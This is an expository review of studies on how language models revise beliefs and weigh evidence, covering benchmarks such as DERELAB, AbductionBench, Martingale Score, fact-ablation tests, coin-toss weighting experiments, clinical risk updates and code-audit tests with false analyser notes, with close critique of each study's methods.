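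Most real evidence comes without such numbers, so the model has to work out what it implies. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026). A model saw which flights a traveller chose, inferred whether the traveller cared about price, duration or something else, and recommended one of three new flights. Gemma-2 9B, a small model from 2024, did little better than chance. After training on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, it agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. The researchers warn that this agreement doesn't prove the model calculates as the assistant does, because many different estimates of a traveller's preferences lead to the same recommendation.

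## The case that models hold to earlier beliefs against the evidence

In the cancer-trial test, the models received the evidence before they had answered anything. In a long conversation or a research task with many steps, counter-evidence often arrives after the model has answered. Jeripity Venkata found that Claude and GPT-5.5 followed a supplied sentence less often when they had already answered, and several other researchers report a much stronger tendency for models to stick to what they first said. Their tests differ a good deal in how well they rule out other explanations.

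### Revising answers about invented things

DERELAB, a program that Sadhu and colleagues released in August 2026, generates conversations in which the right answer changes as new facts arrive. For example, a conversation might begin with the rule that tools are generally made of titanium and the fact that the Zibber is a tool. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the Zibber is made of titanium. It then receives new facts one at a time, such as that the Zibber is an exception to the rule, and answers again after each one. Because the names are invented, the only earlier belief the model can hold to is its own previous answer.

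The program builds each conversation from a graph of rules, which lets it calculate the right answer at every turn. Facts about a specific thing override rules about the larger class it belongs to. If two rules conflict and neither is more specific, the right answer is "unknown". A third of the 900 conversations in the main set test default reasoning, which uses chains of general rules with exceptions. The others test inheritance, where a property passes down a tree of categories unless something blocks it. In the default-reasoning conversations, the model also labels each new fact as strengthening the hypothesis, weakening it or having no effect.

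Sadhu and colleagues sorted the turns into five conditions:

| Condition | Model's previous answer | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | Strengthens the hypothesis |
| C2 | Yes | Weakens the hypothesis |
| C3 | No | Sounds negative but has no effect |
| C4 | No | Neutral, with no effect |
| C5 | Unknown | Strengthens or weakens the hypothesis |

Their main measure, BiasGap, is the model's accuracy in C1 minus its accuracy in C2, so a model with no bias would score 0. On default reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right on 97.0% of C1 turns and 3.5% of C2 turns, a BiasGap of 0.935. Their second measure, the odds ratio, divides the odds of a right answer in C1 by the odds in C2, so a model with no bias would score 1. GPT-5.1's odds were 0.970 / 0.030, or about 32, in C1 and 0.035 / 0.965, or about 0.036, in C2, which gives a ratio of 891.

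BiasGap and the odds ratio can give different impressions. Google's Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-12B had almost the same BiasGap, 0.088 and 0.082, but their odds ratios were 18.1 and 2.9. The larger model was right on 99.4% of C1 turns, and when accuracy is that close to 100%, a few more or fewer errors change the odds a lot. It also made fewer errors than the smaller model in C2, so its higher odds ratio doesn't mean it was worse at revising.

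Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, on both types of task. They could calculate an odds ratio for 19 of the 20 combinations, and 17 of those showed a statistically significant bias. The BiasGap ranged from 0.08 to 0.94 in 16 of the 17, but was only 0.008 for Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning on the default reasoning tasks.

Some models labelled a new fact as weakening the hypothesis but still answered the question wrong. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the C2 facts but gave the right answer on only 20.3% of those turns. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that these models recognise what the fact implies but fail to revise their conclusion.

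However, the models had answered the question before they labelled the fact, so the label may have depended on the answer. When Sadhu and colleagues had six models label the fact first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling C2 facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. The BiasGap stayed about the same or grew for all six, so the order doesn't explain it. But the labels are weak evidence of what a model could work out before it answered. The six did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, the two models with the largest mismatch.

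Sadhu and colleagues describe the mismatch as a model keeping its "yes". For GPT-5-mini, a simpler explanation may be that it moved from "yes" to "unknown" when the right answer was "no", which also counts as wrong. They also report an anchoring rate, which is how often a model ends on its first answer even though the right answer has changed along the way. GPT-5-mini's rate on default reasoning was 2%. If it had kept "yes" after four in five weakening facts, it should have ended on "yes" much more often than that. Moving to "unknown" would explain the correct labels, the wrong answers and the low anchoring rate. It would also be defensible in some conversations, because an exception halfway along a chain of rules removes the reason for the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. On inheritance tasks, the same model was right on 99.7% of C2 turns. GPT-5.1's anchoring rate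 on default reasoning was 43%, so it probably did keep its first answer in many cases.

### Confirmation bias or repetition

Confirmation bias means giving evidence more weight when it agrees with an existing belief. A model that ignored all new facts and repeated its last answer would not have this bias, but it would be right on every C1 turn and wrong on every C2 turn, so its BiasGap would be 1. A model that always answered "yes" would get the same score. The table compares these possibilities when a strengthening fact makes "yes" the right answer and a weakening fact makes it "no".

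| Previous answer and new fact | Model that repeats its last answer | Model with confirmation bias | Model that always answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", then strengthening | Right | Right | Right |
| "Yes", then weakening | Wrong | Often wrong | Wrong |
| "No", then strengthening | Wrong | Often wrong | Right |
| "Unknown", then strengthening | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "Unknown", then weakening | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

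BiasGap uses only the first two rows, where the three models barely differ. The third row would reveal a preference for "yes", but it isn't one of the five conditions. The last two rows would separate repetition from confirmation bias, because a model that has answered "unknown" has no belief to confirm. DERELAB includes them as C5, but neither bias measure uses them. C3 and C4 don't help much either, because a model can get both right by repeating "no".

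Other DERELAB results rule out pure repetition for at least some models. Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of the irrelevant facts in the easier tree-shaped inheritance tasks. Negative wording clearly affected Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which labelled about 80% of the C3 facts as weakening even though an earlier fact had already defeated the hypothesis.

It's also possible that exceptions are harder to process than confirmations, whatever the model has said before. To test this, a researcher could give the same facts to a copy of the model that has not answered yet. If the errors disappeared, the earlier answer would be the likely cause. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers would also help. Jhang's test did both, although it used ordinary situations instead of chains of rules. Strengtheners and weakeners moved gpt-6.1-sol's estimates by almost equal amounts,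 which confirmation bias would not predict.

### Evidence that arrives in stages

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 27 datasets about finding explanations, raises the same question with real subjects. In one dataset, the model has to name the group behind a set of cyberattacks. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as the group's motives, techniques and past incidents. The model receives them over four to six turns and names one group after each turn. Eight models worked through 50 cases each.

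In 78.5% of these 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from 40% to 44% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 24% to 30% for GPT-5.6-Luna, and did not change for the other six models. The reported accuracies imply that only 72 runs were right at both the first and the last turn, so in at least 242 of the 314 runs where the answer never changed, that answer was wrong.

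Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. That may be true, but a model can only name the right group if it learned in training which groups use which techniques. Otherwise, more evidence won't lead it to the right name and gives it no particular reason to replace one guess with another. Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model, changed its answer in 48% of its runs and never reached the right group.

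The dataset also doesn't specify which group the evidence favours after each turn. If the first few items are the most informative, an early answer that never changes could be reasonable. The case for anchoring would be much stronger if giving the same items in a different order changed the final answer. Salimi and colleagues also ran each case only once per model, with the models' built-in reasoning off or at its minimum. In DERELAB, extended reasoning cut Qwen3-32B's BiasGap on default reasoning from 0.670 to 0.008, so the reasoning setting could matter a lot.

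### Agents that gather their own evidence

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it, for example, run a simulation or operate a microscope. Software called the scaffold passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested three models with two scaffolds in more than 25,000 runs across eight areas of science. The models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are all now over a year old. Some tasks followed a known procedure. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution by adding chemicals and observing what happened.

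To study how the agents used evidence, the researchers sampled traces, which record an agent's reasoning, actions and results. They used only traces from the scaffold that makes the model write out its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, then marked which steps depended on which. On 25 traces, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. Two experts also annotated 773 traces by hand, using a different set of categories.

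In 68% of the sampled traces, the agent gathered a piece of evidence and did not take it into account. In 71%, it never updated a belief. It revised a belief in response to evidence against a hypothesis in only 26%, and in 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested.

The 68% figure counts every trace in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, which puts the sample at 619 traces. A long trace with a single unused measurement therefore counts the same as one in which the agent ignored all the evidence. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision, so we can't infer that agents kept a refuted hypothesis in the other 74%.

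Unused evidence was also most common in the procedural tasks, where the agents performed best, at 82% compared with 60% in the tasks that depended on testing hypotheses. Some of the unused evidence, such as routine results, probably needed no response. An agent may also act on a result without writing that it did so, which its trace might not show.

Ríos-García and colleagues blame the models rather than the scaffolds. In their abstract, they attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model (the language model without its scaffold) and 1.5% to the scaffold. These figures come from a statistical analysis of which agents completed their tasks, not which agents used evidence. The 41.4% is the share explained by the models' reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated from the models' answers to separate sets of questions. The task and its breadth explained another 30.1%.

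The researchers also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. This helped with procedural tasks, but in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run.

Even so, a comparison of two fairly ordinary scaffolds can't rule out that another scaffold would help. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes one built for this problem. An agent with a standard planning scaffold proposed hypotheses, ran tests and collected evidence, but never stated a belief and updated it. The new scaffold has the agent record how probable it considers each hypothesis and link every change to a particular piece of evidence. With it, the agent completed the full cycle, from proposing hypotheses to updating its beliefs. A scaffold can therefore make an agent write down its revisions, but that alone doesn't mean its conclusions are better.

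### Updates that can be predicted in advance

Labelling traces requires someone to judge which evidence the model should have responded to. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test that avoids this judgement by measuring whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change.

Under Bayes' rule it shouldn't. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that a squirrel caused the power cut. Using the same invented likelihoods as before, the chance that the electrician finds tooth marks is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925. If she finds them, the probability of the squirrel rises to about 0.486. If she doesn't, it falls to about 0.0055. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, equals the starting probability:

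0.0925 × 0.486 + 0.9075 × 0.0055 ≈ 0.05

The report will change the householder's belief, but the average change should be zero. If the householder could predict that the report would, on average, raise the probability of the squirrel, that probability should already be higher. Mathematicians call a sequence of probabilities with this property a martingale.

The Martingale Score measures departures from the property. The researchers collect a model's earlier and later beliefs on many questions and fit a straight line:

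later belief − earlier belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

The score is β₁. A score of zero means that the starting belief has no linear relationship with the change. A positive score means that high starting beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. At a score of 0.10, for example, the change for a question that starts at 80% is on average 5 points more positive than for one that starts at 30%.

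He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, opinions from a Reddit debating forum and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. The average per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions.

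Oddly, the three negative scores came from paper decisions where the model was prompted to argue only for its existing belief. The pattern also depended on how the models reasoned. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

Random error in measuring the starting beliefs can't explain the positive scores. If a rating is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which lowers the score. But a positive score doesn't always mean the model is reasoning badly, because good reasoning leaves beliefs unchanged on average only if the starting probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives 60% to predictions that come true 80% of the time. Careful thought should raise its estimates on average, so it could get a positive score by becoming more accurate. He et al. found that forecasts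 were less accurate in set-ups where the score was further from zero, which counts against this explanation. Still, the reasoning moved beliefs slightly towards the truth on average.

How belief was measured is a bigger worry. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and gave a probability after every step. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the scores may partly reflect how much the text swayed GPT-4o's ratings rather than what the tested model would have answered. Two people each rated about 20 problems, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. The models also received no new evidence while they reasoned, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Their results suggest that a model's reasoning often reinforces its initial view, but don't show that the model would keep that view when given counter-evidence.

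### Taking the evidence away

In fact-checking, a model has to say whether a set of sentences supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to cite the sentences they relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. They call this Fact-Ablated Evaluation. A model that relied only on the supplied evidence should switch to "not enough information" once all of the relevant sentences are gone.

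The table gives results for FEVER, a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy each model kept. Accuracy still means agreement with the label that was correct before the deletions.

| Model | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share kept after one deletion | Share kept after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
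| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |

Deng and colleagues summarise these results with three scores, each of which is higher when the model depended more on the evidence. Immediate Sensitivity is 1 minus the share kept after one deletion. End-State Retention is 1 minus the share kept after four, so despite its name, a high score means little remains. Ideal Offset is 1 minus the average accuracy over the four rounds.

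They conclude that current models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence. The table doesn't support a claim that broad, because two of the four models had almost completely stopped giving the original answer by the fourth deletion. Srikanth and Rudinger's argument about ablation also applies, because a model that can answer without a sentence may still have used the sentence when it was there.

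When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, on claims with their evidence, its accuracy rose from 83% to 96%. But its Immediate Sensitivity fell from 44% to 11%, meaning it depended much less on the sentences it cited. They then trained it on the same kind of claims both with and without the evidence, with "not enough information" as the right answer when the evidence was missing. Accuracy stayed at 96%, and sensitivity rose to 99%. These results show that accuracy and dependence on evidence can change separately. They don't show that the model became better at weighing evidence in general, because the second kind of training closely resembles the test.

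### When keeping the answer is reasonable

A model that keeps a true answer after losing the evidence for it may be doing nothing wrong. Unlike supplying counter-evidence, removing evidence only returns the probability to its earlier value. In the earlier example, the burnt fuse raised the probability that a fuse had blown from 0.60 to 0.96. Deleting the electrician's sentence returns the probability to 0.60, so the best yes-or-no answer is still "yes". Similarly, a model that learned in training that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, one of the FEVER claims, has no reason to doubt it when a supporting sentence is removed.

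This defence works if the question is about the world, but Deng and colleagues told the models to check each claim strictly against the supplied evidence, so a model that answers from memory has not followed the instruction. Even so, the text may still have contained valid evidence after the deletions. Deng and colleagues point out that datasets like FEVER usually mark enough sentences to settle a claim, not every sentence that supports it. After one deletion, a model could often have found another good reason for the same answer. This is less likely after four deletions, so the last column of the table is better evidence of answers from memory than the column before it.

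The defence doesn't apply to the DERELAB results, where the names are invented and the new facts are real counter-evidence. It also doesn't justify the wrong answers that models kept in the cyberattack cases.

A test of whether models respond properly when evidence is withdrawn needs cases where the answer should stay the same as well as cases where it should change. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) built both in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The next message withdraws B's priority and repeats the question. The answer should change unless B also has the highest score.

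A model that always repeated its earlier answer would be right when the answer should stay the same and wrong when it should change. Ten open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, showed nearly the opposite pattern on this task. The other three datasets in the table test logical inference or the ability to track events in short stories.

| Average accuracy after the withdrawal | Answer should stay the same | Answer should change |
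|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| bAbI (short stories) | 64.5% | 56.4% |

All the models chose the right candidate before the withdrawal, so the 46.7% can't be due to difficulty with the original question. Their starting accuracy was lower on the logic tasks, at 63% and 53%, which makes those rows harder to interpret. When the models wrote brief reasoning first, their accuracy on candidates who should have stayed rose to 74.5%. In a few of these responses, the models excluded the candidate whose priority had been withdrawn and compared only the other two, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

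Park and colleagues also told five of the models to review the remaining evidence. Averaged over the four datasets, this raised accuracy by only 3.2 points in cases where the answer should have stayed the same. A general request to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points.

Both this test and DERELAB included Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. If models generally tended to keep their earlier answers, they should do best when the right answer stays the same, but on three of these four datasets the average was much lower in those cases. A message that withdraws a fact and then repeats the question may itself suggest that the old answer was wrong. In DERELAB, the model has to work out what a new fact implies through a chain of up to 20 properties, and nothing in the message suggests that a different answer is needed. The persistence that Sadhu and colleagues found may therefore come more from the difficulty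 of following that chain than from a tendency to keep the earlier answer.

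## The case that models accept evidence without weighing it

A model can change its answer whenever the evidence changes and still misjudge how much that evidence should count. It may treat a rumour like a laboratory result, or eight observations like sixty-four. Researchers who take this view accept that models use the evidence in the prompt, but argue that the weight models give it depends too much on its wording, position and direction, and too little on its strength.

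Earlier studies mostly tested whether models accept evidence at all. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave models retrieved text that contained errors. According to *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), the models replaced their own correct answer with the wrong one in the text in more than 60% of cases, but did so less often when the error was more implausible. That difference suggests weighing, because an improbable claim needs stronger evidence. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because whether it is too high depends on how reliable the text seemed and how sure the model had reason to be of its own answer. Some later experiments avoid this problem by directly measuring how much weight models give the evidence.

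### How many coin tosses an answer is worth

Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen twenty heads in forty. If both started with no idea how biased the coin was, both should now give heads a 50% chance. If the next toss lands heads, the first person should move to 60% and the second only to about 51%, because the second had more evidence for the original prediction.

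In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the content of a belief as the prediction and its weight as the number of new observations the prediction is worth. They measured both in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, using coins with an unknown chance of heads. Some prompts gave a record of every toss in order, and others gave a summary with only the number of heads and tails. Because the tosses are independent, only these two counts matter for estimating the chance of heads. A record of 64 tosses and a summary of the same 64 should therefore lead to the same prediction with the same weight.

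The measurement works as follows:

1. The model receives old evidence in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the tosses are heads.
2. The prompt adds *m* new tosses, usually 16, of which 25% or 75% are heads, and the model gives its estimate.
3. The researchers fit a straight line to the estimates from many such prompts:

estimate = *c* + *a* × (old share of heads) + *S* × (new share of heads)

The slope *a* shows how much the old evidence still affects the answer, and *S* shows how much the new tosses affect it. (This *a* has nothing to do with the *a* that described a prior in the earlier coin formula.) The weight of the old evidence is then:

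*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82, or about 0.78, and *S* is 16/82, or about 0.195. The denominator is 82 because a prior that treats every bias as equally likely counts as two extra tosses. The weight *w* is 16 × 0.78 / 0.195 = 64, which matches the number of old tosses. If a model's answers all stay too close to 50%, both slopes shrink in the same proportion and *w* doesn't change, so the measure separates cautious answers from badly weighted evidence.

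Li and colleagues asked for the estimate in two ways, as the number of heads to expect in the next 100 tosses and as the probability that the next toss would land heads. The two answers should match. The table shows how much weight four of the models gave to 64 tosses.

| Model | Expected count: record | Expected count: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
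| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models treated a record of 64 tosses as if it contained between 20 and 53, and a summary as if it covered between 9 and 151. Larger models did no better. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, and 2.5 in the three largest.

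These errors affect how much new evidence counts. With 64 old tosses, 16 new ones should have a fifth of the influence. If the model treats the old tosses as worth 20, the new ones have 44% of the influence, and if it treats the old tosses as worth 151, the new ones have less than 10%.

The difference appears even without fitting a line. For the six smaller models, the researchers picked records and summaries that had led to almost the same estimate and added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four models, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. In Qwen3-32B, it moved equally far after both, but only when the question was about the next toss.

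The three smallest models barely used the number of tosses in a summary. When the stated number rose from 8 to 64, the weight they gave the summary should have grown eightfold, but it grew by a factor of 3.5 at most and in some cases fell. In Qwen3.8-27B it grew too much, by a factor of 15. Wording also affected the weight. When the prompt attributed a figure for the coin to an outside source, Llama-3.1-8B kept that figure as its expected count after sixteen new tosses. When the question was about the next toss, it gave the same figure as much weight as 54 tosses.

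Gupta and colleagues had found that models discount earlier flips, which could explain why records were worth too little. But discounting can't explain why a summary was worth 9 in one model and 151 in another, because a summary has no earlier or later flips.

### What written reasoning changes

The weights were nearly right when models could reason before answering. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The same 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total.

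Li and colleagues propose that a model answering directly keeps no count of its evidence. Each time it answers, it makes a new estimate from the text in the prompt, and the weight it gives the evidence depends on how that text presents it. To test this, they inserted a prediction into the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, so that no text supported the prediction. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses removed at least three quarters of the prediction's effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left the effect in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the inserted prediction lasted about as well as one based on real tosses, so the explanation doesn't fit every model equally well.

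Other results suggest that written reasoning matters. In their protein test, Filbry and colleagues got good probabilities from models only when the models could reason first. They also found that stronger models' probabilities were mostly coherent within one conversation but often broke basic rules, such as adding up to one, across separate conversations. We would expect this if the model recalculates its estimates from whatever text is present. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that extended reasoning greatly improved inferences from evidence but only slightly improved the choice of which evidence to collect.

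The coin results therefore count most against models that answer directly. Among closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave a summary and its record each a weight near 64, though Claude's reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of its record. Tosses are also unusually easy to count on paper, whereas an electrician's report or a witness statement has no number for a model to write down and add up.

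### Passages that deserve less trust

Ordinary passages vary in reliability, unlike the tosses in a coin test. Besides the correct and stray passages, Kim and colleagues gave models false passages and passages that reached the right answer for a bad reason. For maths problems, the last kind was a faulty solution that happened to end with the right number.

| Maths problems | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-3.5: stated confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: stated confidence |
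|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solution supplied | 8% | 0.74 | 24% | 0.92 |
| Correct solution | 95% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Faulty solution, right answer | 84% | 0.99 | 54% | 0.83 |
| False solution | 2% | 0.93 | 17% | 0.88 |

GPT-3.5's results fit the view that models accept evidence without weighing it. It used the answer from a faulty solution almost as often as the answer from a correct one, with nearly the same confidence. A false solution made it more confident and less accurate. In contrast, GPT-4o was less confident after a faulty solution than with no solution, and it gave the right number much less often than after a correct one.

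Passages that gave bad reasons, such as an account of how the word "mitochondria" came to someone's mind, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions from 73% to 88%, close to the 91.5% it reached with proper explanations. Kim and colleagues conclude that models fail to handle unreliable evidence. But not every such gain is an error, because a vague memory is still weak evidence and can settle a question when there is nothing better. A model should, however, be less confident when the evidence is weaker. GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.90 after these passages and 0.99 after proper explanations, so it did distinguish between them to some extent.

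The clearest departure from Bayes' rule was that irrelevant passages lowered average confidence on science questions from 0.85 to 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.93 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. These figures are weak evidence about current models.

### The information processing gap

Chen and colleagues treat a language model as an information processing rule, a procedure that turns a prior and some evidence into a new set of probabilities. Their measure, the information processing gap, is how far those probabilities are from the ones Bayes' rule would give.

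The idea of an information processing rule comes from the economist Arnold Zellner. As *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) explains, Zellner compared the information a rule takes in with the information it puts out, and showed in 1988 that Bayes' rule is the only one that neither loses information nor adds any that was not there. For a list of hypotheses, his measure of loss works out as:

loss = sum over hypotheses of *q* × log(*q* / *p*)

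Here *q* is the probability the model gives after the evidence, and *p* is the probability that follows from its own prior and likelihoods by Bayes' rule. In the squirrel example, tooth marks should raise the probability from 5% to about 49%. A model that jumped to 80% would have a loss of about 0.21, and one that stayed at 5% would have a loss of about 0.47. Because this kind of loss is positive in both cases, it shows that a model updated by the wrong amount, but not whether it accepted too much or too little.

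*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that the loss, like the coherence coefficient, measures how consistent a model is with its own prior and likelihoods, not how close it is to the truth. This is how the rules of thumb in Chen and colleagues' tests could have larger gaps and still give better answers. A large gap is therefore a reason to examine the model's probabilities, but it doesn't by itself show that the model weighed the evidence wrongly.

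### Patients who get worse or better

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used records of intensive-care patients to test whether models respond equally to good and bad news. Qwen3-8B estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers then kept the patient's history and the earlier estimate fixed and changed only the new breathing measurements. In the strongest version, the patient's breathing rate changed by 14 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and extra oxygen by 4 litres a minute.

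| Strength of the new evidence | Average change after worsening | Average change after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

The model clearly used the strength of the evidence. Its estimates moved further as the evidence got stronger in almost every case, and they didn't move when the prompt reported that there was nothing new. But the difference between the two columns looks wrong.

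Part of the difference could come from the scale, since a risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. Worsening still had the larger effect for moderate and strong evidence, by 0.06 and 0.16, but for subtle evidence there was a small difference the other way.

This correction doesn't give zero for a Bayesian reasoner either. Suppose the risk is 20%, and one finding multiplies the odds by 4 while another divides them by 4. The first finding alone should raise the risk to 50%, and the second alone should lower it to about 6%. As shares of the available room, those changes are 0.38 and 0.71, so the correction makes equal evidence look stronger when it points downwards, and does the opposite for patients with high starting risks. The scale can't explain the largest asymmetry in the study,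 0.32, because it was in the group with the lowest starting risks, where equal and opposite evidence should normally give a negative number.

But the evidence may not have been equally strong. Zeng and Zhang kept every measurement within physiological limits, and oxygen saturation can't exceed 100%. A patient at 97% can lose 7 points but gain only 3, and the loss is probably far more informative. They didn't calculate what a Bayesian would conclude from either change, so their results show that the response was unequal but not how much of the difference was a mistake.

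### Whether a shift of 26 points is too large

In a second experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the clinical evidence fixed and changed only the risk that the prompt presented as the model's previous assessment. Raising that figure from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26.2 points on average. In a separate set of patients, for whom the model estimated the risk of needing drugs to support blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points.

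If the earlier figure is a real prior and the current measurements are new evidence, Bayes' rule requires a shift, often a much larger one:

| Likelihood ratio of the current evidence | Risk if the prior is 10% | Risk if the prior is 90% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| 9 | 50% | 99% | 49 points |
| 25 | 74% | 99.6% | 26 points |

Evidence against the need for a ventilator gives the same differences. On this assumption, a 26-point shift is right for an individual patient only if the current evidence favours one outcome by about 25 to 1. If that evidence is weaker, the model should have moved more.

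However, if the earlier figure adds no information to the prompt, the correct shift is zero, and that seems closer to the truth here. The prompt summarised the patient's measurements over the previous 24 hours, and the last assessment took place 24 hours after admission, so the summary covered nearly everything an earlier assessment could have used. Using the earlier estimate as well would count the same measurements twice. The fields for the reasons behind that estimate were also blank.

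But the prompt's instruction to keep or revise the model's previous assessment in light of new evidence suggests that the assessment was a sensible starting point. A reasonable reader could have given it some weight. The 26-point shift shows that the supplied number affected the answer, but we can't call the whole shift an error without deciding what the number stood for.

Giving the model its own real earlier assessments provides better evidence of over-acceptance. This made 46% of its new assessments less accurate than estimates from the current data alone, and 30% of them more accurate. Average error rose in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Warning Qwen3-8B that its earlier assessment might be wrong slightly reduced that assessment's influence but slightly increased the average error. However, the model was already poor at the task. Without the earlier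 assessment, its average squared error was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% for every patient.

### Code auditors that check alarms more than assurances

Likelihoods are less of a problem when the model can check a claim for itself. Liu and Gao asked models to find security flaws in short computer programs and gave them notes from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. They paired each flawed function with its repaired version. For some flawed functions, they replaced the true notes with a false claim that the missing safety check was present, and for some repaired ones, they supplied a false claim that the check was missing. The model could refute either claim by reading the code in the prompt.

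DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. It correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms. Its written answers suggest why false assurances lowered its accuracy and false alarms did not. It disputed 80% of the false alarms, often after going to the line in question and finding the check, but only 28% of the false assurances.

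Accuracy can hide this pattern, because a model that calls almost everything flawed has little room to be misled by an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

asymmetry = shift towards "safe" after false assurances − shift towards "vulnerable" after false alarms

They defined this measure after seeing results from four model configurations, then fixed their prediction before testing seven new models. The average asymmetry in the new models was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11, while false alarms moved them slightly away from "vulnerable".

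Two models didn't fit the pattern well. Kimi-k2.6 labelled most functions flawed and hardly responded to either kind of false note. Qwen-plus disputed assurances more often than alarms. False assurances barely affected its accuracy on the first set of functions but lowered its detection rate from 89% to 78% on a later set, so its apparent resistance depended on the sample.

Confirming that a check is absent may be harder than finding one that is present. To test this, the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate request. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually detect both. The gap was wider for whole functions, where the model had to refute every false claim, so difficulty probably explains some of the asymmetry. The prompt also described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, which gave the model a reason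 to trust the notes. But that description applied equally to alarms and assurances, so it can't easily explain why the model checked one more than the other.

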